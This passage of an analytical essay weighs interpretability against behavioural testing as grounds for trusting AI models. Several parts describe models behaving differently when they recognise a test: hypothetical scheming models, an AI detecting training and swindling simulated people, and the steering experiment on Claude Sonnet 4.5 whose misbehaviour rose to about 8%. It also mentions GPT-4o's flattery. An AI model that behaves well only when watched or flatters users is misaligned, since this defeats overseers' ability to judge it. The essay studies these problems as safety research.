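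He cites the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion effort to simulate the brain from individual neurons upward, which he thinks failed because brains are irreducible. Several commenters thought poor management and inflated promises could explain the failure just as well.

Park claims only that advanced AI will "plausibly" be irreducible. He also accepts that a coarse-grained model, which ignores fine detail, can make reliable predictions about an irreducible system. For example, an ecologist can't say which tree will fill a particular gap in a forest but may know roughly what mix of species the forest will have. Park objects that such predictions are limited in scope.

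The AI researcher Erik Jenner replied that limited predictions may be the ones people need. Nobody can predict the moves of AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, without running it, but someone who roughly understood how it searches ahead and gives high scores to winning positions could predict that it would win. Similarly, researchers might find a computation inside an AI that seems to check whether the AI is still in training. They could change the result and see whether the AI began trying to swindle the simulated people around it. Jenner called this picture unrealistically optimistic, but pointed out that irreducibility doesn't rule it out. Just running the AI would also be a bad way to detect the kind of scheming that worries Gao.

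Park answered that researchers would have to be very lucky to find such facts quickly, and that a guess about an AI's intentions is not guaranteed to hold in a new environment. Another commenter objected that no science except fundamental physics offers such guarantees. Coarse-grained models do badly in ecology and well in chemistry, and it is hard to know in advance which interpretability will resemble. The same commenter disliked the idea of irreducibility because it treats how hard a system is to predict as a yes-or-no property rather than a matter of degree.

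Some mathematical work supports Jenner's side. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld studied the 256 simplest cellular automata. Each is a row of cells containing 0 or 1, and a fixed rule sets each cell's next value from its own value and those of its two neighbours. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, gave each block a single value, and looked for a new rule that would predict the blocks' values without reference to the cells inside them. They found one for 240 of the 256 automata.

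Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. But if every three cells become one block, and the block counts as 1 only when all three cells are 1, then the blocks follow rule 128, under which a block stays 1 only if it and both its neighbours are 1. Any unbroken run of 1s therefore loses one block from each end at every step. We can tell without simulating the individual cells that a run of ten blocks will be gone after five steps.

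Rule 110 is a harder case, because it can carry out any computation that a computer can, and it is the only one of the 256 rules known for certain to be irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld could still predict that, for every starting row, the sequence 01010 never appears after the first step. They call this result trivial, and as physics it is, but it has the same form as a claim Olah thinks is worth establishing, that a model will never lie. In a follow-up, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, they argue that almost all cellular automata become simple at a large enough scale.

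These results come from systems very unlike neural networks. Every cell in an automaton obeys the same short rule, while a large network has billions of different weights. The method also finds whatever predictions exist, which may not include the one somebody needs. Still, rule 110 exposes a gap in Park's argument. Producing one answer from a language model takes little compute, so it hardly matters if there is no quicker way to get it. But there are far too many possible inputs to try them all, and a simple statement can hold for all of them even if the system is irreducible on each one.

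Park's argument about the environment is stronger. An AI's actions change the world, and those changes lead to new inputs that nobody anticipated. Even complete knowledge of the AI's circuits would not cover how the world responds, so the four-premise argument would still need its premise about the conditions of use.

### A terabyte model and a paragraph of explanation

In AI Frontiers, the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and his co-author Laura Hiscott make a broader argument that does not depend on whether irreducibility matters.

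Hendrycks and Hiscott begin with complex systems, in which huge numbers of components affect each other through weak connections. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following molecules, and psychologists rarely explain behaviour neuron by neuron. Modern AI models are complex in the same way, and they say this complexity is what makes the models powerful. They add that people can't fully explain even their own decisions. A driver who picks one of two identical parking spaces usually can't say why.

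This shows that working up from the smallest parts takes a lot of effort and that scientists usually have better options, but not that it is impossible. The examples are also weaker evidence against it than they seem. Weather models apply the physics of heat and moving air, though to blocks of atmosphere that may be kilometres wide. The driver example is weak because she can only rely on introspection. A scientist who could read and alter every neuron in her head might do better.

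An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte, which is about a paragraph of text and a billionth of a terabyte. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that if so short an explanation could capture what the model does, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for spotting a pedestrian in an image, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

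Part of this view can be proved. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, measures a model's complexity by the length of the shortest program that reproduces its behaviour. If an explanation is also a program, and is shorter than that one, it must be wrong about at least one input. Otherwise it would reproduce the model's behaviour, which no program that short can do.

The proof doesn't give the length of the shortest program, and no general method can compute it. The file of weights gives only an upper limit, because much of the file may be redundant. So a terabyte of weights doesn't by itself mean that a complete explanation must be close to a terabyte long.

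Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, bring in how well the model performs. They prove that an AI can't work in a complex environment, perform well, and have an explanation that is both short and completely faithful. Leaving out some small terms, their inequality is

surprise + length of explanation ≥ complexity of the correct output

Surprise is the number of bits by which the model fails to predict the correct output, and complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces that output from the input. The reasoning is that a complete explanation lets someone calculate the model's predictions, and a few more bits then pick out the correct output. Together, the explanation and those bits form a program that produces the correct output, so they can't be much shorter than the shortest such program.

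This inequality is weak when the outputs are short. A program can always produce a page of text by containing that page, so the complexity of a one-page answer is never much more than a page. For a chatbot that gives one-page answers, the inequality sets a minimum length for a complete explanation of not much more than a page. The minimum could be higher for a system that produces books or detailed images.

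Suzuki and Wang also compare the size of a model with what a person can read or memorise. A small model with 7 billion weights, stored at 8 bits each, contains 56 billion bits. A person reading English day and night takes in about 4 billion bits a year, so would need 14 years to read the weights. The record for memorising digits of pi is 70,000, or about 233,000 bits. Although the weights describe the model with complete accuracy, they are useless as an explanation of it.

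But people who want to trust a system for a stated task seldom need to reproduce everything it does. Suppose a program looks up results in a table with a trillion entries, and its last line turns any negative result into zero. No short summary could reproduce the table, yet anyone who reads the last line knows that the program never outputs a negative number for any input. Suzuki and Wang accept that partial explanations can be useful, and recommend that researchers explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its application. Rao proves that explanations of a model's behaviour in one region of inputs can be much simpler than explanations of all its behaviour. The proofs don't settle whether large networks have anything like that last line, so researchers would have to find out by experiment.

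As the final step in their AI Frontiers article, Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that much of a model's size is used to handle unusual cases that no simple rule covers, and that a short explanation leaves these cases out. Many of the dangers are also in these cases. They cite the psychologist Bob Rehder, who found that explaining things encourages people to look for general patterns and can make them overlook exceptions.

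I think this step damages trust the most. If an explanation correctly predicts a model's behaviour on 99.9% of requests, and the model receives a million requests a day, the explanation will be wrong about a thousand of them. Like the laws of training, it can be accurate on average and still fail on a request that matters.

Even so, an explanation has to lose some exceptions only if it is less complex than the model, and the mathematics doesn't imply that the lost exceptions are dangerous. An explanation might be wrong only about which of two synonyms the model chooses. To make a practical decision, someone therefore has to find out where the explanation fails, and that search could take an enormous amount of work. Rao shows that, for a broad class of smooth functions, the length of an accurate explanation can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. If each input needed ten sample values,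 ten inputs would require 10 billion combinations, and a hundred inputs would require 10¹⁰⁰. Checking that many combinations is impossible in practice, and a function with no helpful structure offers no shortcut. Interpretability researchers are relying on trained networks having a lot of structure.

Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that researchers should work from the top down, and they favour representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity spread across many neurons.

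### Closed, deterministic and built by people

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) replies to people who think meaningful interpretability is impossible. He writes that neural networks are "closed, deterministic systems that we designed and built ourselves". Biologists study organisms, which are none of these things, and he sees no reason for AI researchers to be less ambitious.

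A commenter on Park's post who had worked in neuroscience described how large the advantage is. A neuroscientist may train mice for months, insert probes that record a tiny fraction of the brain's activity, and get noisy data from a few animals with different brains. An interpretability researcher can read every number in the network exactly, run an experiment, and repeat it on an identical copy a moment later. She may also know the training data, although outside researchers often lack it for commercial models.

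This is a strong reply to anyone who argues from the difficulty of biology. Experiments are much easier to run on networks, so a method that would be hopeless in a brain may be merely laborious in a network. But that ease doesn't ensure that a simple explanation exists. The Game of Life is also closed, deterministic and built by people, yet people still had to run the R-pentomino to learn what would happen to it. Potts's word "designed" also needs qualifying, since nobody designed the learned circuits. And a network is no longer closed once it answers strangers or browses the web.

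Biologists have also explained less about whole organisms than Potts's comparison may suggest. They have learned enough about cells to make vaccines and edit genes, but they have never derived the workings of a whole animal from its molecules, and doctors still run clinical trials on drugs whose chemistry they know well.

In August 2025, Potts wrote that he still had no success story of interpretability making AI safe. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became absurdly flattering, people noticed from its behaviour, and the company fixed it by changing the later stages of its training and its standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit responsible. Potts writes that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely in the near term on large teams of people and AIs trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest seriously in interpretability, because he expects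 those tests to start failing as the stakes rise.

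## The view that a record of behaviour is enough

Potts would rely on tests in the near term because interpretability isn't ready. Shen goes further and argues that people who can run a model whenever they like never strictly need to look inside it.

### Trust as a contract

When we trust a colleague, we count on her ability, goodwill and honesty. Shen thinks only ability and consistency apply to an AI, because an AI is a function that gives the same output whenever someone repeats a run exactly, which nobody can do with a colleague. The people who deploy an AI have motives, but Shen treats trust in them as a separate problem. For example, two countries can each believe that the other's nuclear weapons work without trusting the other to use them well.

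Trusting a model then means expecting it to fulfil a contract. The contract specifies a range of inputs, one or more tasks that measure what the model does with them, and a test that turns the measurements into success or failure. For example, a hospital might specify chest X-rays from its own scanners, and count the model as a success if it catches at least 95% of pneumonia cases and wrongly flags at most 10% of healthy patients. Its trustworthiness is a probability:

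P(the model meets the contract | the evidence about its behaviour)

This is a subjective probability, so two people with different evidence can reasonably disagree about it.

If the hospital has plenty of suitable X-rays, it can estimate the answer directly. Suppose the model catches 480 of 500 pneumonia cases, or 96%. The margin of error is about two percentage points, so the hospital needs more cases before it can be sure that the model catches at least 95%. If it has no suitable X-rays, it has to infer the answer from evidence about other inputs. According to Shen, developers of early medical models often tested a model on data from one hospital and mistakenly concluded that it would work at another.

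Shen uses the term "behaviour certificate" for a piece of evidence together with the conclusion someone draws from it. Many certificates come from running the model, but some come from knowing how developers built it. If a model treats every item in a list alike, regardless of position, and averages the results, the order of the list can't affect its answer, just as 2, 3 and 7 average to 4 in any order. Someone who knows the architecture can be sure of this for every possible input without running the model. Shen therefore allows for proofs about how a model will behave as well as records of its behaviour, and denies only that people must understand what the network learned.

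### Running a model and seeing inside it

Shen ranks people's access to a model by level. At level 0, a person doesn't know that the model exists, though it may be making decisions about her. At level 1, she knows what goes in and what comes out, but has little chance to run it. At level 2, she can run it at will on any input. At level 3, she can also see how it reaches its answers. Someone who uses an online translator has level 2 access to that model, but may have level 0 access to the same company's advertising model.

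On this view, level 2 is enough because a contract concerns only what the model does with its inputs. A person at level 2 can run the model on any input and measure the result, so she can gather the evidence she needs without seeing inside it.

This shows that she *could* find out, though Shen concedes that doing so may take enormous effort. A chatbot's contract covers nearly anything a person might type, so she can run only a sample and must assume that the remaining inputs resemble it. Being able to run the model doesn't justify that assumption. The assumption is fairly safe for the hospital, which cares about an average and can draw its sample from the same scanners that will produce future X-rays. It is much less safe if the contract is that the model must never do something, if failures are too rare to appear in a sample, or if the model can detect a test.

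To show that interpretability is not sufficient, Shen imagines someone who can see inside a model but can't run it. Shen admits that this hardly ever happens. If the model and the contract are both simple, reading may be enough, as with the program whose last line turns negative results into zero. But as programs grow, programmers stop relying on reading and run tests. The computer scientist Donald Knuth warned users that a piece of his code might contain bugs because he had "only proved it correct, not tried it." Some questions about some programs can only be answered by running them. Shen therefore limits the claim to "many real problems".

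Few people would disagree with that limited claim. Feynman's engineers ran the complete engine, and Gao checks explanations by running the network. The claim that interpretability isn't necessary is more controversial. It contradicts official advice from NIST, the American standards agency, which Shen cites as having written that people need explainability to determine whether an AI system is trustworthy.

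Shen accepts that knowing how a model works inside can greatly reduce the data needed to test it. Researchers found that one image classifier used spoons to recognise chocolate sauce, because its training photographs of sauce showed spoons more often than jars. A tester who knows this can predict that the model will miss sauce without a spoon, and may see sauce wherever there is a spoon. A handful of photographs is enough to check, whereas a tester without this knowledge might go through thousands before noticing a pattern. Shen thinks this kind of knowledge is most useful for finding faults. Even dozens of discoveries that a model had learned the right things would be weak evidence that it will work well.

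Knowing how a system works inside can also help when the contract is vague. A person who sees how a lending model works may conclude that it is unfair before she can define what makes it unfair. Shen would rather she define the unfairness first and have developers build a model that avoids it. That is good advice for a model that reads chest X-rays, but it is harder to follow for a general-purpose assistant, because its makers can't list in advance everything they would object to.

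Explanations also have drawbacks. Shen cites research in which people relied more on a transparent model than on a black box, even when the transparent model performed worse, and were less able to correct its mistakes.

### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London defended a similar view by pointing to medicine. Structural engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know nearly all the causes that matter, but doctors rarely know that much about the body. London cites Aristotle's observation that a healer who knows from experience that chicken is good for patients may do better than a theorist who knows only that lean meat is healthy.

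One of London's examples is lithium, a treatment for bipolar disorder. The Australian psychiatrist John Cade discovered its use in 1949 while testing a mistaken theory that a poison in the body caused mania. He was injecting guinea pigs with compounds of uric acid, chose a lithium compound because it dissolves easily, and noticed that the animals became calm. He then gave lithium to ten patients with mania and reported striking improvements. Danish researchers published a placebo-controlled trial in 1954, and American regulators approved the drug in 1970. Researchers are still unsure how it works. Lithium is poisonous at doses not far above those that help, and some early patients died. Doctors made it safer by measuring how much was in a patient's blood, which they could do without knowing how the drug works.

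Plausible theories have done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less extensive operations because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that they were wrong. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, although researchers usually have some theory of why each one should help.

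London wants hospitals to treat medical AI much as they treat drugs. Developers should test a system on data from several places, look for the conditions in which its accuracy drops, and run trials that compare it with current practice. Regulators should then limit its use to the tasks on which it passed these tests. If a hospital chooses a less accurate system because people can understand it, the hospital will miss diagnoses that it could have made.

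That last point matters only if hospitals have to choose between accuracy and explanation. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that extra complexity makes an explanation harder to understand, but it is still an explanation. They also point out that if more accurate networks are less explainable, and nobody can assess the trustworthiness of a network she can't explain, then greater accuracy makes trustworthiness harder to assess. Yet accuracy ought to count in a system's favour. If a hospital can have both accuracy and explanation, London's argument gives it no reason to refuse the explanation.

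London also responds to the case of the pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low risk. The model correctly identified who was likely to die under the usual care, so the mistake would be using it for a different task. London concludes that people need to understand what the data can support, which they can do without understanding the model.

This is a good diagnosis, but an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem, because the asthma patients in the test data had received the same aggressive treatment. Somebody had to ask how asthma affected the model's predictions. They could have found out without looking inside the model, by changing only the asthma entry in a patient's record and running the model again, but they needed a reason to try that entry out of the many in a medical record.

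A drug's record also stays relevant for longer than an AI model's. Lithium is the same substance that Danish patients took in 1954, but developers often replace an AI model within months, and the new one may not behave like the old one. It also matters whether a doctor checks an AI model's answer. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), a review of the debate, finds a compelling case against unexplained systems that act on their own, but not against all unexplained medical AI.

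### Belief from a reliable process

*Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) provides a philosophical theory that would support this way of trusting computers. The paper is about computer simulations, and it begins with a problem that the philosopher Paul Humphreys named epistemic opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to a person if she doesn't know everything about it that is relevant to justifying its result. It is *essentially* opaque if, given human limitations, she couldn't know all of this. A large climate simulation carries out more steps than anyone could check in a lifetime. If people had to check every step, nobody would be justified in believing the simulation's results.

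Durán and Formanek avoid this conclusion by drawing on reliabilism, a theory of knowledge that the philosopher Alvin Goldman developed. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't explain the process. Goldman compares such a process to a reliable espresso machine. If a good cup came from a reliable machine, rather than by luck from a bad one, the next cup is more likely to be good. Under computational reliabilism, a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation usually produces true results.

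Durán and Formanek add a requirement that Goldman leaves out. If a researcher relies on a method to show that her simulation is reliable, she also needs reasons to trust the method. Those reasons may need reasons of their own, and Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where the chain of reasons ends.

They list four sources of evidence for reliability: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. *Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) extends the theory to machine learning and adds the scientific knowledge that people build into a system and the debate about its results. Durán presents these sources as an alternative to examining an algorithm's internal workings, but several of them depend on someone having examined those workings.

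| Indicator | What people do | Do they need to know the internals? |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Check that the program carries out the intended mathematics correctly | Usually, since they analyse the code |
| Validation | Compare results with measurements of the world | No |
| Robustness analysis | See whether different models agree, then look for the shared structure that explains why | Only to find the structure |
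| History of successes and failures | Prefer techniques with a good record | Partly, since they must know which techniques the system uses |
| Expert knowledge | Judge the system's assumptions and whether its results are plausible | Yes for the assumptions, no for the results |
| Built-in scientific knowledge | Check that the system uses sound concepts and theories | Yes |
| Scientific debate | Repeat results and compare them with other findings | Not usually |

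Knowing a model's internals can help explain its results. Durán and Formanek describe a comparison of two flu simulations, one that represented the individual people of Italy and one that divided the population into regions linked by travel. Both predicted nearly the same peak time for an epidemic, but the regional model predicted that 5–10% more of the population would be infected. The researchers who compared the models traced the difference to the regional model's assumption that people within a region mix evenly. They could do this because people had written that assumption into the model. If two neural networks' results differed by the same amount, researchers could measure the gap just as easily, but they would have no written list of assumptions to check.

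Durán also rejects some systems that have passed their tests. In 2016, the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people, and reported an accuracy of about 95%. To check that it wasn't just finding patterns in noise, they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%, about the same as guessing. Durán still considers the system unreliable, because whether someone is a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances that don't appear in a face. People can't reach this verdict from the network's score, but they can reach it without examining the network's inner workings, since they only need to know that its inputs were photographs. Durán writes that reliability is "not merely a matter of track record", so computational reliabilism supports a weaker claim than the one that a record is enough.

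### Where a good record runs out

In 2004, Humphreys advised computational scientists to stop insisting on transparency where they couldn't have it, and to improve their models by trial and error. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, agrees that a record of success is important but thinks Humphreys gives up too early. Often people can check a computer's result only with another computer, so an error can be recorded as a success. For example, scientists on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same model in two standard cosmology packages and found coding errors that other cosmologists had not known about.

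The scientists noticed the errors by comparing the two programs' outputs, which doesn't require looking inside either program. But this method requires a second program, and a disagreement doesn't by itself show which one is wrong. To get the programs to agree closely, the scientists also had to check details of how they did their calculations.

Creel separates three things people might know about a system: its algorithm, how the code carries out that algorithm, and how the program ran on a particular machine with particular data. When balloons carry telescopes high into the atmosphere, cosmic rays can flip bits in the equipment and corrupt the data. Someone could understand the algorithm and the code perfectly and still miss this, so one kind of inside knowledge may not be enough.

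A record can mislead people even when every success in it is real. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments, and Durán describes it as accurate for patients in the United States. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to those of local doctors. A Danish hospital could not have learned about this disagreement from a longer record of American cases.

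Humphreys later raised a harder problem for reliabilists. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) explains the problem and tries to answer it. Some errors are too rare to affect a system's success rate but so serious that people should stop calling it reliable. For example, the Ariane 5 rocket reused guidance software that had worked on Ariane 4. On Ariane 5's first flight, in 1996, the rocket's horizontal speed produced a number too large for the 16 bits the program had set aside, and the rocket destroyed itself soon after launch. That failure barely changed the software's success rate, but nobody would have trusted the same software on another Ariane 5 flight.

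Durán replies that reliability always depends on conditions. Our eyes reliably recognise a barn on a clear day, and their failure in fog doesn't make us distrust them permanently. Similarly, if a face-recognition system fails on people wearing masks, its users should suspend their trust until the masks come off or developers fix the system. When a serious error occurs, they should run the system again under similar conditions. An error that doesn't recur may have been bad luck, but if it does recur, they should find out which of their indicators was wrong and replace it.

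Sometimes nobody thought of the relevant check. NarxCare, a system for identifying patients who may be misusing prescription drugs, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. Durán says the people around the system have to catch the error in such cases, for example by checking her medical history. He concedes that his conditions probably won't cover every case, but thinks serious errors are a problem for every account of why we should believe algorithms.

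He is right that transparency doesn't remove the problem. The Ariane programmers could read every line of their code, and the fault was still there. But most of his reply is about how people should revise their trust after something has gone wrong. The Danish hospital needs to know beforehand which conditions matter, and a record collected entirely without masks contains no evidence about the effect of masks.

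People can look for the limits deliberately, as London recommends. Thompson's team ran engines until they broke, and doctors learned how much lithium in the blood was too much. Both groups had a good idea of what to vary. But an image classifier might depend on any of thousands of details in a photograph, and a tester who doesn't know about the spoons has little reason to remove them. Shen would count the discovery about the spoons as a behaviour certificate, so someone who accepts the contract account can still have good reason to look inside.

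## Standards of interpretability that do not start from the parts

A tester who wants to find out about the spoons may have to look inside the classifier, but she could start with its mistakes about chocolate sauce and examine its inner workings only as far as she needs to, instead of working up from its neurons. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several standards for explanations like hers. Anyone who uses one to decide whether to rely on a system has to ask what counts as a successful explanation, how to measure that success, and how much trust it can support.

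### Explaining at the right level

The philosopher Hilary Putnam used a peg and a board to argue that the best explanation often ignores the smallest parts. In his example, as described in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism* (Sober 1999), the board has a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch on each side. A cubical peg with sides of 15/16 of an inch fits through the square hole but not the round one, because its face measures about 1.33 inches from corner to corner. A physicist could in principle derive the same result from the particles in the wood, but Putnam thought that would be a "terrible" explanation, since nearly all the detail would be irrelevant. The geometric explanation is also more general, because it covers steel pegs as well as wooden ones, and Putnam counted this as an objective merit.

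Sober replies that an explanation with too much detail is still an explanation. Describing every particle tells us more than we wanted to hear, but it doesn't get the cause wrong, as saying that the peg fits because it is green would. Sometimes people want the detail. Scientists learn why smoking causes cancer by finding out which ingredients of the smoke are responsible, even if different cigarettes contain different ones. Someone trying to make a safer cigarette needs to know that chemistry, even though someone deciding whether to smoke doesn't.

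Lugg objects in *Putnam on reductionism* that scientists can reduce one theory to another by deriving it, whether or not the derivation is illuminating. A correct derivation, however tedious, would also be enough for trust. But the physicist's derivation would cover only the arrangement of particles she started from, so she would need another for the next peg. The geometry covers every rigid peg at once, and people who rely on a neural network would like something that covers its inputs in the same way.

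The geometric explanation assumes that the peg is rigid and stays the same size. If damp makes the peg swell by a tenth of an inch, it will no longer go through the square hole. People who rely on a higher-level explanation therefore need to know enough about the lower level to tell when the explanation's assumptions hold.

In *Vision*, Marr (1982) made a similar argument about perception, comparing it to flight, which cannot be understood by studying only feathers. A biologist needs aerodynamics to see what the feathers are for. Marr also thought it useless to explain the fast Fourier transform, a method for splitting a signal into its frequencies, by describing the transistors of the computer that runs it. Neither example is a reason to ignore the parts, since someone who knows aerodynamics knows what to look for in a feather and can learn a lot from it.

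Of Marr's three levels, interpretability researchers most want to recover the algorithm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think an explanation at this level should be detailed enough to turn into a working program, which researchers can then compare with the network. It should also be shorter than a list of everything the network does, though shortness isn't enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original document but doesn't help anyone understand it.

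The philosopher Daniel Dennett described levels of explanation as ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, people predict its behavior from its physical make-up. From the design stance, they assume it works as its designer intended, which is how most of us know that an alarm clock will ring at seven. From the intentional stance, they treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and expect it to act accordingly. People usually take the intentional stance when they play chess against a computer, and Jenner took it when he predicted that AlphaZero would win.

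Dennett's stances save work by making assumptions, and the predictions can fail when those assumptions are false. The design stance assumes that a system works as designed, so it fails for a broken clock. It is shaky for a trained network even when nothing is broken, because nobody designed what the network learned. The intentional stance fails if people are wrong about the system's goals, as they would be about a scheming model that behaved well in every test. Someone who assumes the wrong goal will keep making good predictions until the circumstances change.

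### Finding a direction for a trait

Researchers can also look inside a network for a pattern of activity across many neurons that goes with a high-level concept, such as honesty. They don't first have to work out what each neuron does. This approach is called representation engineering, and Hendrycks and Hiscott favour it.

Suppose she wants to know whether a model thinks it is taking a test. She gives it some prompts which state that it is in a test and others which state that it is talking to a real user, and records the activity of one layer each time. If the layer has three neurons, the average activity might be (4, 1, 2) for the test prompts and (1, 1, 3) for the real-user prompts. She subtracts the second list from the first:

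(4, 1, 2) − (1, 1, 3) = (3, 0, −1)

This is her direction for "test". To score a new prompt, she multiplies each neuron's activity by the matching number in the direction and adds the results. The average test prompt scores 3×4 + 0×1 − 1×2 = 10, and the average real-user prompt scores 0. A new prompt with activity (3, 2, 1) scores 8, so the model is probably treating it as a test. She can then try to stop the model from treating it as a test by subtracting the direction from the layer's activity while the model runs, which researchers call steering. That leaves (0, 2, 2), which scores −2.

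In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his interpretability team at Google DeepMind, Nanda (2025) describes how Anthropic's researchers used this method on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had misbehaved 0% of the time in their tests for misaligned behaviour (behaviour that conflicts with its developers' intentions), but it had also become much better at recognising tests. When the researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it may be in a test), the rate of misbehaviour rose to roughly 8%.

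The researchers could not have learned this by repeating the original tests. Still, 8% isn't necessarily the rate at which the model would misbehave with real users. If the direction also contained something related to misbehaviour, subtracting it might have caused some of the bad behaviour. Nanda's team doubts this happened but thinks researchers should check. They could, for instance, subtract unrelated directions of the same length and see whether the rate rises as much.

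A good direction's scores must identify the trait in prompts that the researcher didn't use to find the direction, and adding or subtracting the direction must change the trait without changing much else. A developer could reasonably use such a direction to watch for a known problem or to correct a misleading test, but not to show that the problem is absent, because the model might represent the same thing differently in other circumstances.

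In *Does Explainable AI Need Cognitive Models?*, Budding and Zednik (2024) argue that trust requires both prediction and control. A bank wants to predict whether its credit-scoring program will treat women and men equally, and a carmaker wants to know how to fix a vision system that misses cyclists. Some methods, such as LIME, use only the model's behaviour. LIME makes small changes to an input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The formula may suggest that a model answered "cat" because of the pointy ears, but the model may not represent ears at all, so an engineer wouldn't know what to change. With methods that study single neurons, an engineer who finds a neuron that responds to pointy ears has something to change, but that neuron may play no part in the answer "cat". Budding and Zednik want explanations that fit both the model's behaviour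 and its internal workings, like the models that cognitive scientists build of human thinking.

### Coordinated investigation

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, criticise what they call the divide-and-conquer strategy in research on explainable AI. Researchers who follow it divide up the questions people ask, not the network. For example, one method identifies what change would have got a rejected applicant her loan, and another highlights the part of an image that most affected the answer. Kästner and Crook think that such methods are useful for their own purposes, but that nobody can combine the results into an account of how the whole system works.

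Kästner and Crook use the example of CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text from the internet. If someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP could classify the apple as a phone. A method that highlights the important part of the image would pick out the label, but it wouldn't explain why the label counted for more than the apple. Researchers who studied the model more systematically found neurons that respond to both images and text. Anyone who knows this can predict that written labels might confuse the model. Kästner and Crook ask readers to imagine a similar weakness in an airport weapons scanner.

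They say that ordinary reliability tests would not have revealed the problem. A tester could have found it without examining the model's internals, by sticking labels on objects, but as with the spoons, she would have needed a reason to try.

Kästner and Crook want AI researchers to study a complex network as biologists study an organism, by breaking a capacity down into simpler ones, working out which components perform them, and testing the result by experiment. Olah, Cammarata and others did this for the curve detectors in InceptionV1. They grouped neurons by what activated them, then traced the connections back to the input. They found that early layers detect simple edges, later ones combine these into lines and rough curves, and the curve detectors combine those into clean curves.

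The neurons might instead have been responding to a handful of familiar curved objects, so the researchers tested the neurons with artificial curves in different colours, filled and unfilled, and they still responded. One of the researchers then used the explanation to set the weights of a new curve detector by hand, and it responded to images much as the original did. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because a wrong one would probably not have produced a working copy. The original involves about 50,000 weights, but the researchers could describe its method in a few sentences.

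Kästner and Crook hope for explanations like this of a model's entire functional structure. The curve detector shows that the method can succeed, but it occupies only five early layers of an old image model. They answer worries about size by pointing out that patterns repeat. Many neurons in InceptionV1 detect the same shape at different angles, so one explanation covers the whole family. They admit that this approach takes far more work than the methods they criticise, and may be worthwhile only when the stakes are high. Even if companies release models faster than anyone can explain them, findings about one model may carry over to others that work similarly. They also see some benefit in delay, since it would give slow political processes time to respond.

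Kästner and Crook connect this to trust in two ways. European law requires the people who oversee high-risk AI systems to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations", and they think this takes general knowledge of how a system works. They also note that people often trust a technology because they believe someone understands it deeply. That belief is a good reason for trust only if it is true. An expert who understands the curve detector doesn't yet understand the model that contains it. Kästner and Crook accept that even a complete account of the model wouldn't predict everything that happens when people use it.

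*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends the philosopher William Bechtel's advice to look "down, around and up". For a component of a network, this means studying its parts, the other components it works with, and the behaviour they produce together. Williams and colleagues think interpretability researchers neglect this behaviour, even though errors can be clues to the method that produced them. A pupil who answers that 27 + 15 = 32 has probably added the columns separately and forgotten to carry the one. Researchers can look for similar patterns in a model's mistakes before deciding what to look for inside it.

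Williams and colleagues also doubt that there is a single correct way to divide a network into parts. Depending on its settings, a sparse autoencoder may produce one broad feature or several narrow ones. Many researchers treat this as a sign that they haven't found the true features yet, but Williams and colleagues compare it to biology, where one scientist studies organs and another studies cells, and neither has the only correct description. They would choose the division that best helps people explain, predict or change the behaviour they care about. But a division good for controlling what a model writes may be poor for detecting deception, so researchers have to show that it works for each purpose separately.

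### Matching a network to a simpler model

Even if several ways of dividing a network can be useful, researchers still need to rule out the wrong ones. Causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger, Potts and others applied to neural networks in 2021, gives them a way to do so. Researchers propose a simpler model of what the network does and a mapping from each of its steps to a part of the network. They then change a step in the simpler model and make the matching change in the network. If the two always give the same result, the simpler model is a causal abstraction of the network.

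Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. A researcher thinks that it adds the first two and then adds the third:

s = a + b
output = s + c

She also thinks that one neuron holds s. The network answers 6 for the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 18 for the numbers 4, 5, 9. These correct answers don't support her theory, because a network that started with b + c would give them too. So she runs the network on 4, 5, 9, records the neuron's output, and forces the neuron to give that output while the network runs on 1, 2, 3.

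In the simpler model, the matching change replaces s = 3 with s = 9, so the output becomes 9 + 3 = 12. If the network also outputs 12, the result fits her theory. If the neuron holds b + c instead, it carries over 14, and the network outputs 1 + 14 = 15. If the network still outputs 6, it probably isn't using the neuron in this calculation.

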